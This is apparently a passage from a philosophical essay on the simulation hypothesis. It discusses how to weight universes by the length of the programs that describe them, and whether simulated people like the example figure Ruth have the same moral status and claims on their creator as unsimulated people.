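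McQueen objects that it isn't clear what the chances are chances of. Müller's second assumption is that "you" will be in another state next, and McQueen asks whether selves exist in addition to the self states or are made up of them. He argues that neither answer works. If selves exist in addition to the states, patterns aren't the only fundamental things. If a self is only a series of patterns, then the series in which Ruth finds the tree and the series in which she finds bare soil both exist, and it is hard to say what it means for one of them to be more likely to happen to her.

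### Fake universes

The physicist Paul Davies argues in *Multiverse Cosmological Models* that the idea of a big enough multiverse undermines itself. He reasons that if there are enormously many habitable universes, people in some of them will create conscious beings and put them in simulated worlds. By reasoning like Bostrom's, these "fake" universes would greatly outnumber the "real" ones, so we would very probably live in a fake one. But nothing makes the simulators use the same rules in every simulation, so we would have no reason to expect the physics we observe to hold anywhere else, even though that physics is what led us to believe in the other universes.

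This is a serious problem for multiverses based on particular physical theories, such as the theory that our universe is one bubble among many in a rapidly inflating space. It is less of a problem for Tegmark, because his argument doesn't depend on which laws we observe. Davies's contrast between real and fake also doesn't apply in Tegmark's multiverse, where a simulated universe is a mathematical structure like any other.

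It also isn't clear what "outnumber" means here. Suppose there are infinitely many unsimulated universes and each runs a thousand simulations. If you count each unsimulated universe together with its simulations, you find a thousand simulated universes for every unsimulated one. But you could also count a thousand unsimulated universes, then one simulated one, and repeat this forever. You would never run out of either kind and would eventually reach every universe, but simulated universes would look rare.

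To say which kind of universe we probably live in, you need a measure, a rule that gives each universe a weight. Davies himself says probabilities can't be properly defined without one. Egan's claim that chaotic arrangements outnumber orderly ones needs a measure too.

### Why the universes can't all be equally likely

The obvious rule is to give every universe the same probability. This is impossible if the universes form an endless list, as they do on a narrower hypothesis that Tegmark also explores. On this hypothesis, the only structures that exist are those whose relations a computer could work out in a finite number of steps. Each of these has a description of finite length, so you can list them all, starting with the shortest descriptions. (Tegmark admits that nearly every successful theory in physics breaks this restriction, because it uses quantities that vary continuously.)

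Suppose that every universe on the list has the same probability, *p*. The probabilities have to add up to 1. If *p* is zero, they add up to zero. If *p* is more than zero, choose a whole number *n* that is bigger than 1/*p*. The first *n* universes alone then have a total probability of

$$\underbrace{p+p+\cdots+p}_{n\text{ times}}=np>1$$

which is too much. So no value of *p* works. If *p* were one in a million, for example, the first 1,000,001 universes would already break the limit. A mathematician can keep *p* at zero by giving up the usual rule for adding infinitely many probabilities. But then the probability of living in a simulated universe depends on the order of the list, which is the problem we started with.

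Infinitely many unequal probabilities can add up to 1, as in the series 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on. Tegmark suggests giving a universe with an *n*-bit description a weight of 2<sup>−n</sup>. This is the chance of getting a particular *n*-bit computer program by tossing a coin for each bit, with heads for 1 and tails for 0. The chance is 1 in 1,024 for a 10-bit program and 1 in 1,048,576 for a 20-bit program, so a universe with a 10-bit program gets 1,024 times the weight of one with a 20-bit program. If no program is the beginning of a longer one, a single series of tosses can't produce two programs, so the weights never add up to more than 1, however many programs there are.

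Such weights would answer Egan. Suppose that telling the computer "run these laws, with the following exceptions" takes 20 more bits than telling it "run these laws". Every disorderly version of a lawful town has to begin with the longer instruction, so all of these versions together, however many there are, get at most about a millionth of the lawful town's weight. Moravec made the same point without a formula, saying that we are most likely to find ourselves in the simplest universes that can contain us.

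Without some measure, Tegmark's hypothesis predicts very little. *And the math will set you free* (2015) points out that if we are Turing machines, we could exist in any universe where such machines can run. The hypothesis would then predict only that our universe is complex enough to simulate intelligences like ours.

But the length of a program depends on the programming language, and Tegmark calls this a major concern, since no language is the obvious one to use. You can convert a program to another language by adding a translator to the front, and a 30-bit translator can change a weight by a factor of about a billion, more than enough to reverse an advantage of 1,024 to 1. Müller responds by accepting only predictions that hold in every language. These concern patterns that contain a great deal of information, because the more information a pattern contains, the less the choice of language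 matters. He therefore can't say exactly how much likelier one small universe is than another.

### Is a heavier universe more real?

Tegmark asks whether a universe that exists anyway would exist "more" if somebody also ran it on a computer. The forum post *The mathematical universe* asks whether we would feel a million times as real if a simulation of us continued on a million identical computers. If simple universes have more weight than complicated ones, some universes seem to be more real than others.

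Unequal probabilities don't always mean that the less likely thing is less real. A person chosen at random is much more likely to live in India than in Iceland because India has more people, and Icelanders are no less real. But a weight of 1,024 to 1 can't mean that there are 1,024 copies of the simpler universe, because Tegmark holds that matching structures are a single structure.

The weights could instead be a rule about what to believe. All universes could then be equally real. Following the rule, we would expect simple laws, but the rule wouldn't explain why we find them. To explain that, the weights would have to be something in the world that makes us more likely to find ourselves in simple universes. It is hard to see how such weights would differ from the degrees of being that McDaniel defends and van Inwagen rejects.

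Müller avoids the choice by assigning unequal chances to which pattern comes next, rather than treating physical existence as a property that some patterns have and others lack. His theory can therefore keep equal existence, provided that he can answer McQueen's question about whose chances they are.

In many-worlds quantum mechanics, every possible result of a measurement happens in some branch of the universe. The branches have unequal weights but are all equally real, as Davies describes the theory. Physicists know which weights to use because the rule for them matches the frequencies they see in experiments, but nobody has a comparable test for weights based on program length.

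Weights could also make Ruth depend on the engineer again. One program specifies her town directly, and another specifies the engineer's universe and then the town's address in it. If the town grew out of simple laws, the first program might have 1,000 bits and the second 1,300. Running the simulation would then add less than one part in 10<sup>90</sup> to the town's weight.

But suppose that the engineer designed the town by hand and loaded everyone's memories this morning. No short set of laws would produce it, and a program that generated the town directly might have to list billions of details. If the engineer's own universe has simple laws, the shorter program could easily be one that simulates that universe and finds the town on the computer in the office. On Tegmark's view, Ruth's town would exist whether or not anybody ran the simulation, but nearly all of its weight would then come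 from the engineer's simulation.

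## Does a simulated life matter as much as any other?

Ruth's tooth hurts whether or not her town would exist without the computer, and the engineer could stop the pain with a small edit. Suppose the engineer has a toothache too, and has time before lunch either to edit Ruth's tooth or to see a dentist. If Ruth is conscious, is there any reason to think the engineer's pain matters more than hers?

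Chalmers gives a harsher case in *Reality+*. An intelligence agency wants to know how people react to torture, so it creates simulated people with working simulated brains and tortures them. He thinks this would be horrific if these people suffer, and perhaps acceptable if they feel nothing. The issue is whether they have moral status, which means that they count for their own sake. Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, contrast a person with a rock. You can crush a rock without wronging it, but some things are wrong to do to a person because of what the person is owed. (Eliezer Yudkowsky is an AI researcher.)

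### Zombies, chickens and Vulcans

Chalmers thinks moral status requires consciousness. To test this view, he imagines a runaway trolley that will kill one conscious human unless you switch it to another track, where it will kill five zombies. In philosophy, a zombie is a being as much like a human as possible but without any experiences. Most people he polls say you should switch. You could conclude only that conscious beings matter more, or that beings without consciousness don't matter at all. The second conclusion implies that you should save one conscious chicken and let a whole planet of zombies die. People disagree about that case, and his own intuition wavers.

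In the forthcoming paper *Sentience and Moral Status*, Chalmers now says it wouldn't be unreasonable to think that zombies matter to some degree, since they might be intelligent and act for reasons. He still leans towards thinking that they don't matter, but in practice he would save the planet of zombies. He says that even a one-in-a-thousand chance that a zombie matters as much as a chicken would make it reasonable to save a thousand zombies over one chicken.

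The engineer can reason in the same way about Ruth without knowing whether she is conscious. Suppose a thousand people live in the town, and the engineer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that they are conscious. Deleting the town then carries a 10 per cent chance of killing a thousand people, a risk we would not accept when demolishing a building.

The philosopher Peter Singer, like Jeremy Bentham before him, uses a narrower test, under which only beings that can suffer or enjoy things have moral status. Chalmers objects by imagining a "Vulcan", named after the unemotional people in *Star Trek*. His Vulcan is conscious and has goals, such as advancing science, but never feels pleasure or pain. He thinks it would be monstrous to kill one to save an hour's travel. Other philosophers defend the narrower test. If Ruth's toothache hurts, she passes both tests. But if Chalmers is right, the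 engineer couldn't escape all obligations to the town by reprogramming everyone there to feel neither pleasure nor pain.

### Two principles of non-discrimination

Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue for equality using two principles, each of which compares two beings who function in the same way and have the same conscious experience.

- Substrate non-discrimination: if the two differ only in the material that implements them, they have the same moral status.
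- Ontogeny non-discrimination: if the two differ only in how they came to exist, they have the same moral status.

They defend the first by comparing its denial to racism, since the difference between silicon and carbon matters no more in itself than a difference in skin colour. They support the second with human cases. Few people think that a child conceived by in vitro fertilisation counts for less, and even opponents of human cloning mostly accept that a cloned baby would have the same status as any other. *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds* (Bostrom 2001) stated earlier versions of both.

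The principles don't imply that a computer could be conscious. They also allow material and origin to matter indirectly. If a medical procedure caused a fetus to develop without a brain, the child's status would differ from other children's, but only because the child had no mind. A child who lacked a brain from natural causes would have the same status.

Neither principle directly applies to Ruth and the engineer, because they differ in both material and origin. But we can connect them through two imaginary women who are exactly like Ruth except that they are not simulated. One was born in the usual way, and technicians assembled the other from organic molecules. By the ontogeny principle, the assembled woman has the same status as the born one. By the substrate principle, Ruth has the same status as the assembled one. So Ruth has the same status as an ordinary woman, and therefore as the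 engineer.

Ruth's universe also depends on another universe, which the principles don't mention. Chalmers considers the view that unsimulated people have higher status because they are in the top-level universe, and finds it somewhat implausible. He says you shouldn't kill five conscious simulated people to save one ordinary human. To anyone who finds it absurd to sacrifice a human being for a few computer processes, he suggests imagining that we are in a simulation and asking whether it would be acceptable for our simulators to kill five of us to save one of them.

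If someone told us that our lives mattered less because we were simulated, we would disagree. Our objection wouldn't prove much by itself, since people with a bad case also object. But imagining ourselves in that position shows how little our reasons for caring about anyone depend on whether they live in the top-level universe. If we learned that we were simulated, hospitals would have just as much reason to give their patients painkillers.

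### Looking for a counterexample

To refute either principle, we would need two beings with the same kind of mind and a different status. The best candidate comes from an idea Bostrom and Yudkowsky mention, that a being can have moral status because it belongs to a kind whose members normally have minds like ours. Consider a baby with brain damage so severe that she will only ever have a few dim sensations. Many people think she counts as much as any other child. Now suppose the engineer writes a program that functions just as she does, has the same sensations, and was never meant to do more. Most people would think the program counts for much less. If both judgements are right, two beings can function alike and have the same experiences but differ in status because one has human parents and the other doesn't.

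A defender could say that the baby's own claim on us is no greater than the program's, and that we protect her partly for her family's sake. Many people would find that hard to accept. Another reply is that the baby and the program differ in more than origin. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, hold that only psychological and social properties bear directly on moral status, but they count relationships such as parenthood among these properties, and they consider what might have been as well as what is. The baby has parents and might have had a full mind, and neither is true of the program. This reply keeps the wording of the principles but weakens them, because nearly every difference in origin comes with some other difference.

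Even if the counterexample succeeds, it gives the baby a higher status than her own mind would justify. It doesn't lower the status of beings with full minds, including Ruth, who has an ordinary adult mind. Schwitzgebel and Garza challenge anyone who ranks one being above another to name a relevant difference between them. Someone who ranks the engineer above Ruth could cite species or living in the top-level universe, but would then have to explain why either matters apart from its effects on what people think, feel and do together.

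### What the engineer owes Ruth

If Ruth has the same status as any human stranger, the engineer owes her at least what people owe strangers. Bostrom and Yudkowsky add that creators may have special duties, just as parents have duties to their own child that they wouldn't have to someone else's identical child. Bostrom's 2001 list includes a duty not to create people whose lives are unlikely to be worth living, and a duty to provide fairly for the people you do create. He also thinks creators share responsibility for what their creations do, to the extent that they controlled what sort of beings they made.

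Schwitzgebel and Garza compare the creator of an artificial person with an employer, a parent and a god. They think someone who runs a simulated world could literally be its god. The engineer started Ruth's world, exists outside its space, can override its laws and could end it. Schwitzgebel and Garza conclude that such a person would probably have a god's obligations, including a duty to ensure that nobody inside suffers needlessly.

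Ruth's toothache looks like needless suffering. Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Let's hope we're not living in a simulation*, lists tooth decay among the apparently pointless evils of our own world, along with far worse ones such as the Holocaust. If our world has a simulator, he argues, then either it can't prevent these evils and was reckless to start a world full of people without better controls, or it prefers not to prevent them and is cruel or indifferent. The engineer deleted a lemon tree on Monday and so can't claim to be unable to intervene.

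Theists have long argued that a god may allow some suffering because it serves a greater good, and Chalmers thinks such arguments are about as convincing for simulators as they are for gods. An engineer running a simulated town might reasonably decline to fix every scraped knee, as a sensible parent would. But being busy would not be a good enough reason to leave an infected tooth untreated.

Being busy is a poor excuse anyway, because the engineer controls the town's clock. Bostrom and Yudkowsky suggest, without arguing for it, that when the length of an experience matters, we should measure it by how long it lasts for the person having it. If the town ran a thousand times faster than the office, an hour's delay would give Ruth almost six more weeks of toothache. If the engineer paused the town, the delay would add no pain. So the engineer can pause the town, go to the dentist, and fix Ruth's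 tooth after lunch. Ruth's pain can matter as much as the engineer's even though only the engineer's is urgent.

### Does making someone give you the right to end them?

The engineer might say that Ruth owes her life to the program and can't complain if it stops. Schwitzgebel and Garza call this the objection from existential debt. In their example, you build a robot with a humanlike mind for $1,000 and pay $10 a month to maintain it. After two years, you would rather spend the $10 on a magazine subscription. The robot objects, and you tell it to be grateful for the time it has had, because you wouldn't have built it if you had expected to pay forever.

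Some people defend eating meat by arguing that the rancher wouldn't have raised the steer without planning to slaughter it, and that the steer has had a good life on the whole. Schwitzgebel and Garza aren't sure how well the argument works for steers, but they reject it for people. They imagine a couple, Ana and Vijay, who raise a happy son until his ninth birthday and then kill him painlessly because they want to buy a boat. Ana and Vijay couldn't justify this by saying that they would have stayed childless if they had known they would have to support him until he was eighteen.

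This is convincing, seemingly because nobody can agree to terms before existing. The engineer may have privately planned to run the town for only a year, but Ruth isn't bound by that plan.

Ruth differs from the boy in two real ways. First, an engineer who can't afford the electricity can save her state at almost no cost instead of deleting the town. Second, the engineer could run the town at a tenth of the speed, and nobody there would notice. These options leave the engineer with less excuse for deleting the town than a parent has for giving up a child they can't feed. But storing the town and never restarting it would be no better for Ruth than deleting it.

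Copies and backups may affect how much harm a deletion does, but they do not affect how much Ruth counts. Schwitzgebel and Garza think that if one being splits into five almost identical ones and one of these dies ten minutes later, this is less of a tragedy than the death of someone unique. Similarly, if the engineer deleted Ruth and restored her from a backup made ten minutes earlier, she might lose only those ten minutes, though some people would say that the restored woman was a replacement. The same would be true of a human being with a backup.

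### Equal status and a good life

People can matter equally even if their lives are very unequal. Chalmers says that a Vulcan matters about as much as an ordinary human, but he would not want to become a Vulcan. So the engineer could accept that Ruth has full moral status and still feel sorry for her because she lives in a simulation.

Chalmers thinks this pity would be largely misplaced. He compares life in a rich virtual world with life on a terraformed planet, one engineered to be habitable. The air and lakes there would be artificial, but settlers could still fall in love, raise children and do useful work. If artificial surroundings don't spoil the settlers' lives, they shouldn't spoil Ruth's either.

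Comparing a simulated world to a terraformed planet addresses the simulated world's artificiality better than its dependence on another world, because a terraformed planet is as fundamental as any other planet. The comparison is therefore compatible with Chalmers's concession, in his reply to Helton, that even when two worlds match in their structure and their minds, the unsimulated one may have some extra value from being natural or fundamental.

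Nature is the more plausible of the two. Many people value a wild forest partly because nobody made it, just as they value an original painting more than a perfect copy, and Ruth's world has no wild forest in that sense. But the terraformed planet has none either, and most city dwellers live without one. It is harder to see what fundamentality would add to a life, since the discovery that protons contain quarks didn't make anyone's marriage or career less worthwhile.

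Schwitzgebel thinks a simulated world is also worse because somebody is responsible for every plague in it, and a child's death through murder or neglect is worse than the same death through an accident that nobody could foresee. Chalmers replies that this applies to any created world, simulated or not. He suspects that if we have a creator, the creator is morally imperfect at best, but he isn't sure that this would make things much worse *for us*. We might have more reason both to fear a sudden end and to hope for an afterlife. Ruth's tooth hurts just as much whether or not somebody is to blame, but if somebody is, she has also been wronged.

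### How much of Ruth's world is there?

Chalmers's comparison holds only if the simulated world matches an unsimulated one, and Ruth's doesn't. The engineer's program simulates a small town, so the road out of it leads nowhere. Schwitzgebel calls a simulation catastrophically small if a large share of its inhabitants' everyday beliefs are false because the people, places or events they believe in don't exist. Such a simulation might contain a single city, or have started on 1 April 2024 with fossils, archives and memories already in place, or consist of one person in a room for ten minutes. He puts the probability that we are in any simulation at only 0.1 to 1 per cent, but thinks that if we are in one, there is a substantial chance that it is catastrophically small, and suggests 10, 50 or even 90 per cent.

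Chalmers answers that a small world is hard to fake. Ruth's bag, for example, contains letters from other towns, including one from a man in the capital who answers everything his sister asked him last week. The program has to get that letter from somewhere. Chalmers discusses a remembered video call with Schwitzgebel, and says that simulating the other side of a long conversation convincingly would take something close to a full simulation of the other person. That person would mention friends, who would also appear on screens and write letters, and before long the simulation would include billions of people. An AI system might write the letters, but Chalmers counts one that could pass for a particular person as a detailed simulation too.

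Other shortcuts can leave traces. In an example from the *Online Appendices for Reality+*, a bowl of ice melts while nobody is watching, and the program may only need to work out the temperature of the water the next day. But a hurricane affects so many things that a simplified model would get some effects slightly wrong, and somebody could later analyse those effects. A simulator who controls who looks at what, and when, can take more shortcuts.

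Schwitzgebel replies that the fake needn't be perfect. If people in the city start to notice inconsistencies, the simulators can repair them and rewrite everyone's memories. Chalmers classes this as mind control, a threat that could exist without any simulation, though he admits that code may be easier to manipulate than brains. Chalmers's argument is therefore strong if the simulator starts a small world and leaves it alone, but much weaker if the simulator keeps editing it.

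Both of them also consider how many people each kind of simulation contains. Suppose simulators create a million simulations of one person alone in a room, and one simulation of a planet with a billion people. The planet contains 99.9 per cent of the simulated people, so a simulated person is probably on the planet. The odds would be even only if there were a billion rooms for every planet. Schwitzgebel accepts the reasoning but points out that simulating a planet takes more resources. Our own large simulations, such as climate models, don't include individual people, and we run a great many small ones.

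If simulators devoted the same amount of computation to rooms as to planets, more people would live in rooms only if simulating a person there took less computation. It might, since a room needs no oceans and lasts only minutes, but a billion people on a planet can share the same oceans. Nobody can estimate how much computation either would take per person. Chalmers allows at least a one in ten chance that if we lived in a simulation, it would be small.

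If the engineer loaded Ruth's memories this morning, she never had a childhood, and any dead parents she mourns never lived. That would be a loss, but it wouldn't change her moral status. Schwitzgebel and Garza discuss the replicants in the film *Blade Runner*, whose makers produce them as adults with fictional memories, and hold that being made this way doesn't affect a person's rights.

### Hidden agents

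If Ruth found out that she was in a simulation, she might begin to doubt her memory. Godfrey-Smith says that anyone who seriously suspects this must also suspect that their memories may be "cooked up". Chalmers replies that if simulated things are real, you can believe you are in a simulation and still trust what you remember. Godfrey-Smith agrees that you can, but asks what reason you would have to trust your memories if you think hidden agents with unknown motives control them.

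Godfrey-Smith has a point here. On Chalmers's view, Ruth's memory of watering the lemon tree is true if she watered it, but she can't learn from his view whether she did. She is like a householder who learns that a stranger has always had a key. The discovery isn't evidence that the stranger has moved anything, but the householder can no longer be as sure that nothing has been moved. How much Ruth should worry depends on what she can learn about the engineer, and all her evidence about the engineer has come through the engineer's machine.

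Susan Schneider's *Illusory World Skepticism* (2024) considers simulators who want to deceive us. It argues that we might live in an illusory world, and that this possibility is a serious threat to our knowledge. As Chalmers describes her scenario, an AI system sets up the simulation, and its world might have fake laws of physics and be full of misinformation. He answers that simulators who intend to deceive can fail. If the engineer is amused that Ruth believes in her lemon tree, and Chalmers is right about what "tree" means, then the engineer is mistaken, not Ruth. The laws of Ruth's universe may also be nothing like those of the engineer's, but she was never making claims about the engineer's universe.

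False news is different, because if the engineer filled the town's newspaper with invented wars, Ruth would be wrong about them. Chalmers accepts this, and says that people in an unsimulated world can be deceived in the same ways. That is a fair defence of simulations in general, but it offers little comfort to people whose news can come only from the engineer.

### Empty neighbours

Ruth could lose more if her neighbours have no experiences. Chalmers's argument from structure supports the claim that her lemon tree is real, but it doesn't guarantee that she has a conscious friend. Helton, in *The Simulation Hypothesis, Social Knowledge, and a Meaningful Life*, gives two reasons why simulators might leave most of their people without experiences. They might have moral qualms about creating billions of conscious beings, many of whom would foreseeably have terrible lives, or they might want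 to save computing power.

Grace Helton, a philosopher at Princeton, argues that in many lives the value of knowing other minds swamps the value of knowing the rest of the world. Suppose God told you that you knew what the people around you thought and felt, but knew almost nothing about shrubs and atoms. After the shock, you might be curious or even delighted. If God told you instead that you knew all about shrubs and atoms but not whether your friends and family felt anything, you would be horrified, and might wonder whether your life had been worth living. Helton compares a meaningful life to a stew. Knowledge of the rest of the world is like salt, which improves a plain broth but may add nothing to a stew that is already full of flavour.

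Chalmers agrees with Helton that a world of people without minds would be very bad, but thinks she is slightly wrong about why. He thinks the loss is that your friends lack minds. If they have minds and you merely guessed right that they do, you have lost little. He also thinks how bad such a world would be depends on the person, since a gardener or a mathematician may get a great deal out of life that doesn't come from other people. Ruth has a lemon tree but spends her working day calling on her neighbours, so both might matter to her.

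He also doubts that many conscious people live in such worlds, even if such worlds are common. Suppose there is one shared simulation, in which everybody is conscious, and a million solipsistic ones, each with only one conscious person.

| | Number of simulations | Conscious people in each | Empty people in each | Conscious people in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 1 | 1,000,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000,000 |
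| Solipsistic | 1,000,000 | 1 | 999,999,999 | 1,000,000 |

There are a million times as many solipsistic simulations as shared ones, but the shared one has a thousand times as many conscious people as all the solipsistic ones combined. So if you are conscious and in one of these simulations, you are probably in the shared one.

This reply is stronger here than it was for people alone in rooms, because each solipsistic simulation still has to produce the behaviour of almost a billion other people. Running a million of them would take a great deal of computing power unless simulating people without consciousness took extremely little. The reply's weak point is that it depends on somebody running a shared simulation. If every simulator had the scruples that Helton describes, nobody would run one, and every conscious person in a simulation would be the only conscious person in it. Chalmers's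 argument about replacing neurons offers another answer. If it is right, simulators who copied our brains in detail would create conscious people whether they wanted to or not. He isn't certain of this, and simulators might produce humanlike behaviour by a method that takes less computing power.

The engineer's scruples are open to question. Suppose the engineer could replace everyone in the town except Ruth with programs that talk and behave convincingly but feel nothing. If the engineer did this from the start, the thousand neighbours would never feel a toothache, and if Chalmers is right about consciousness, the engineer would owe them nothing. But Ruth would have spent her life among friends who never cared about her. The engineer could prevent that by making the neighbours conscious, but would then have a thousand more people to protect from pain.
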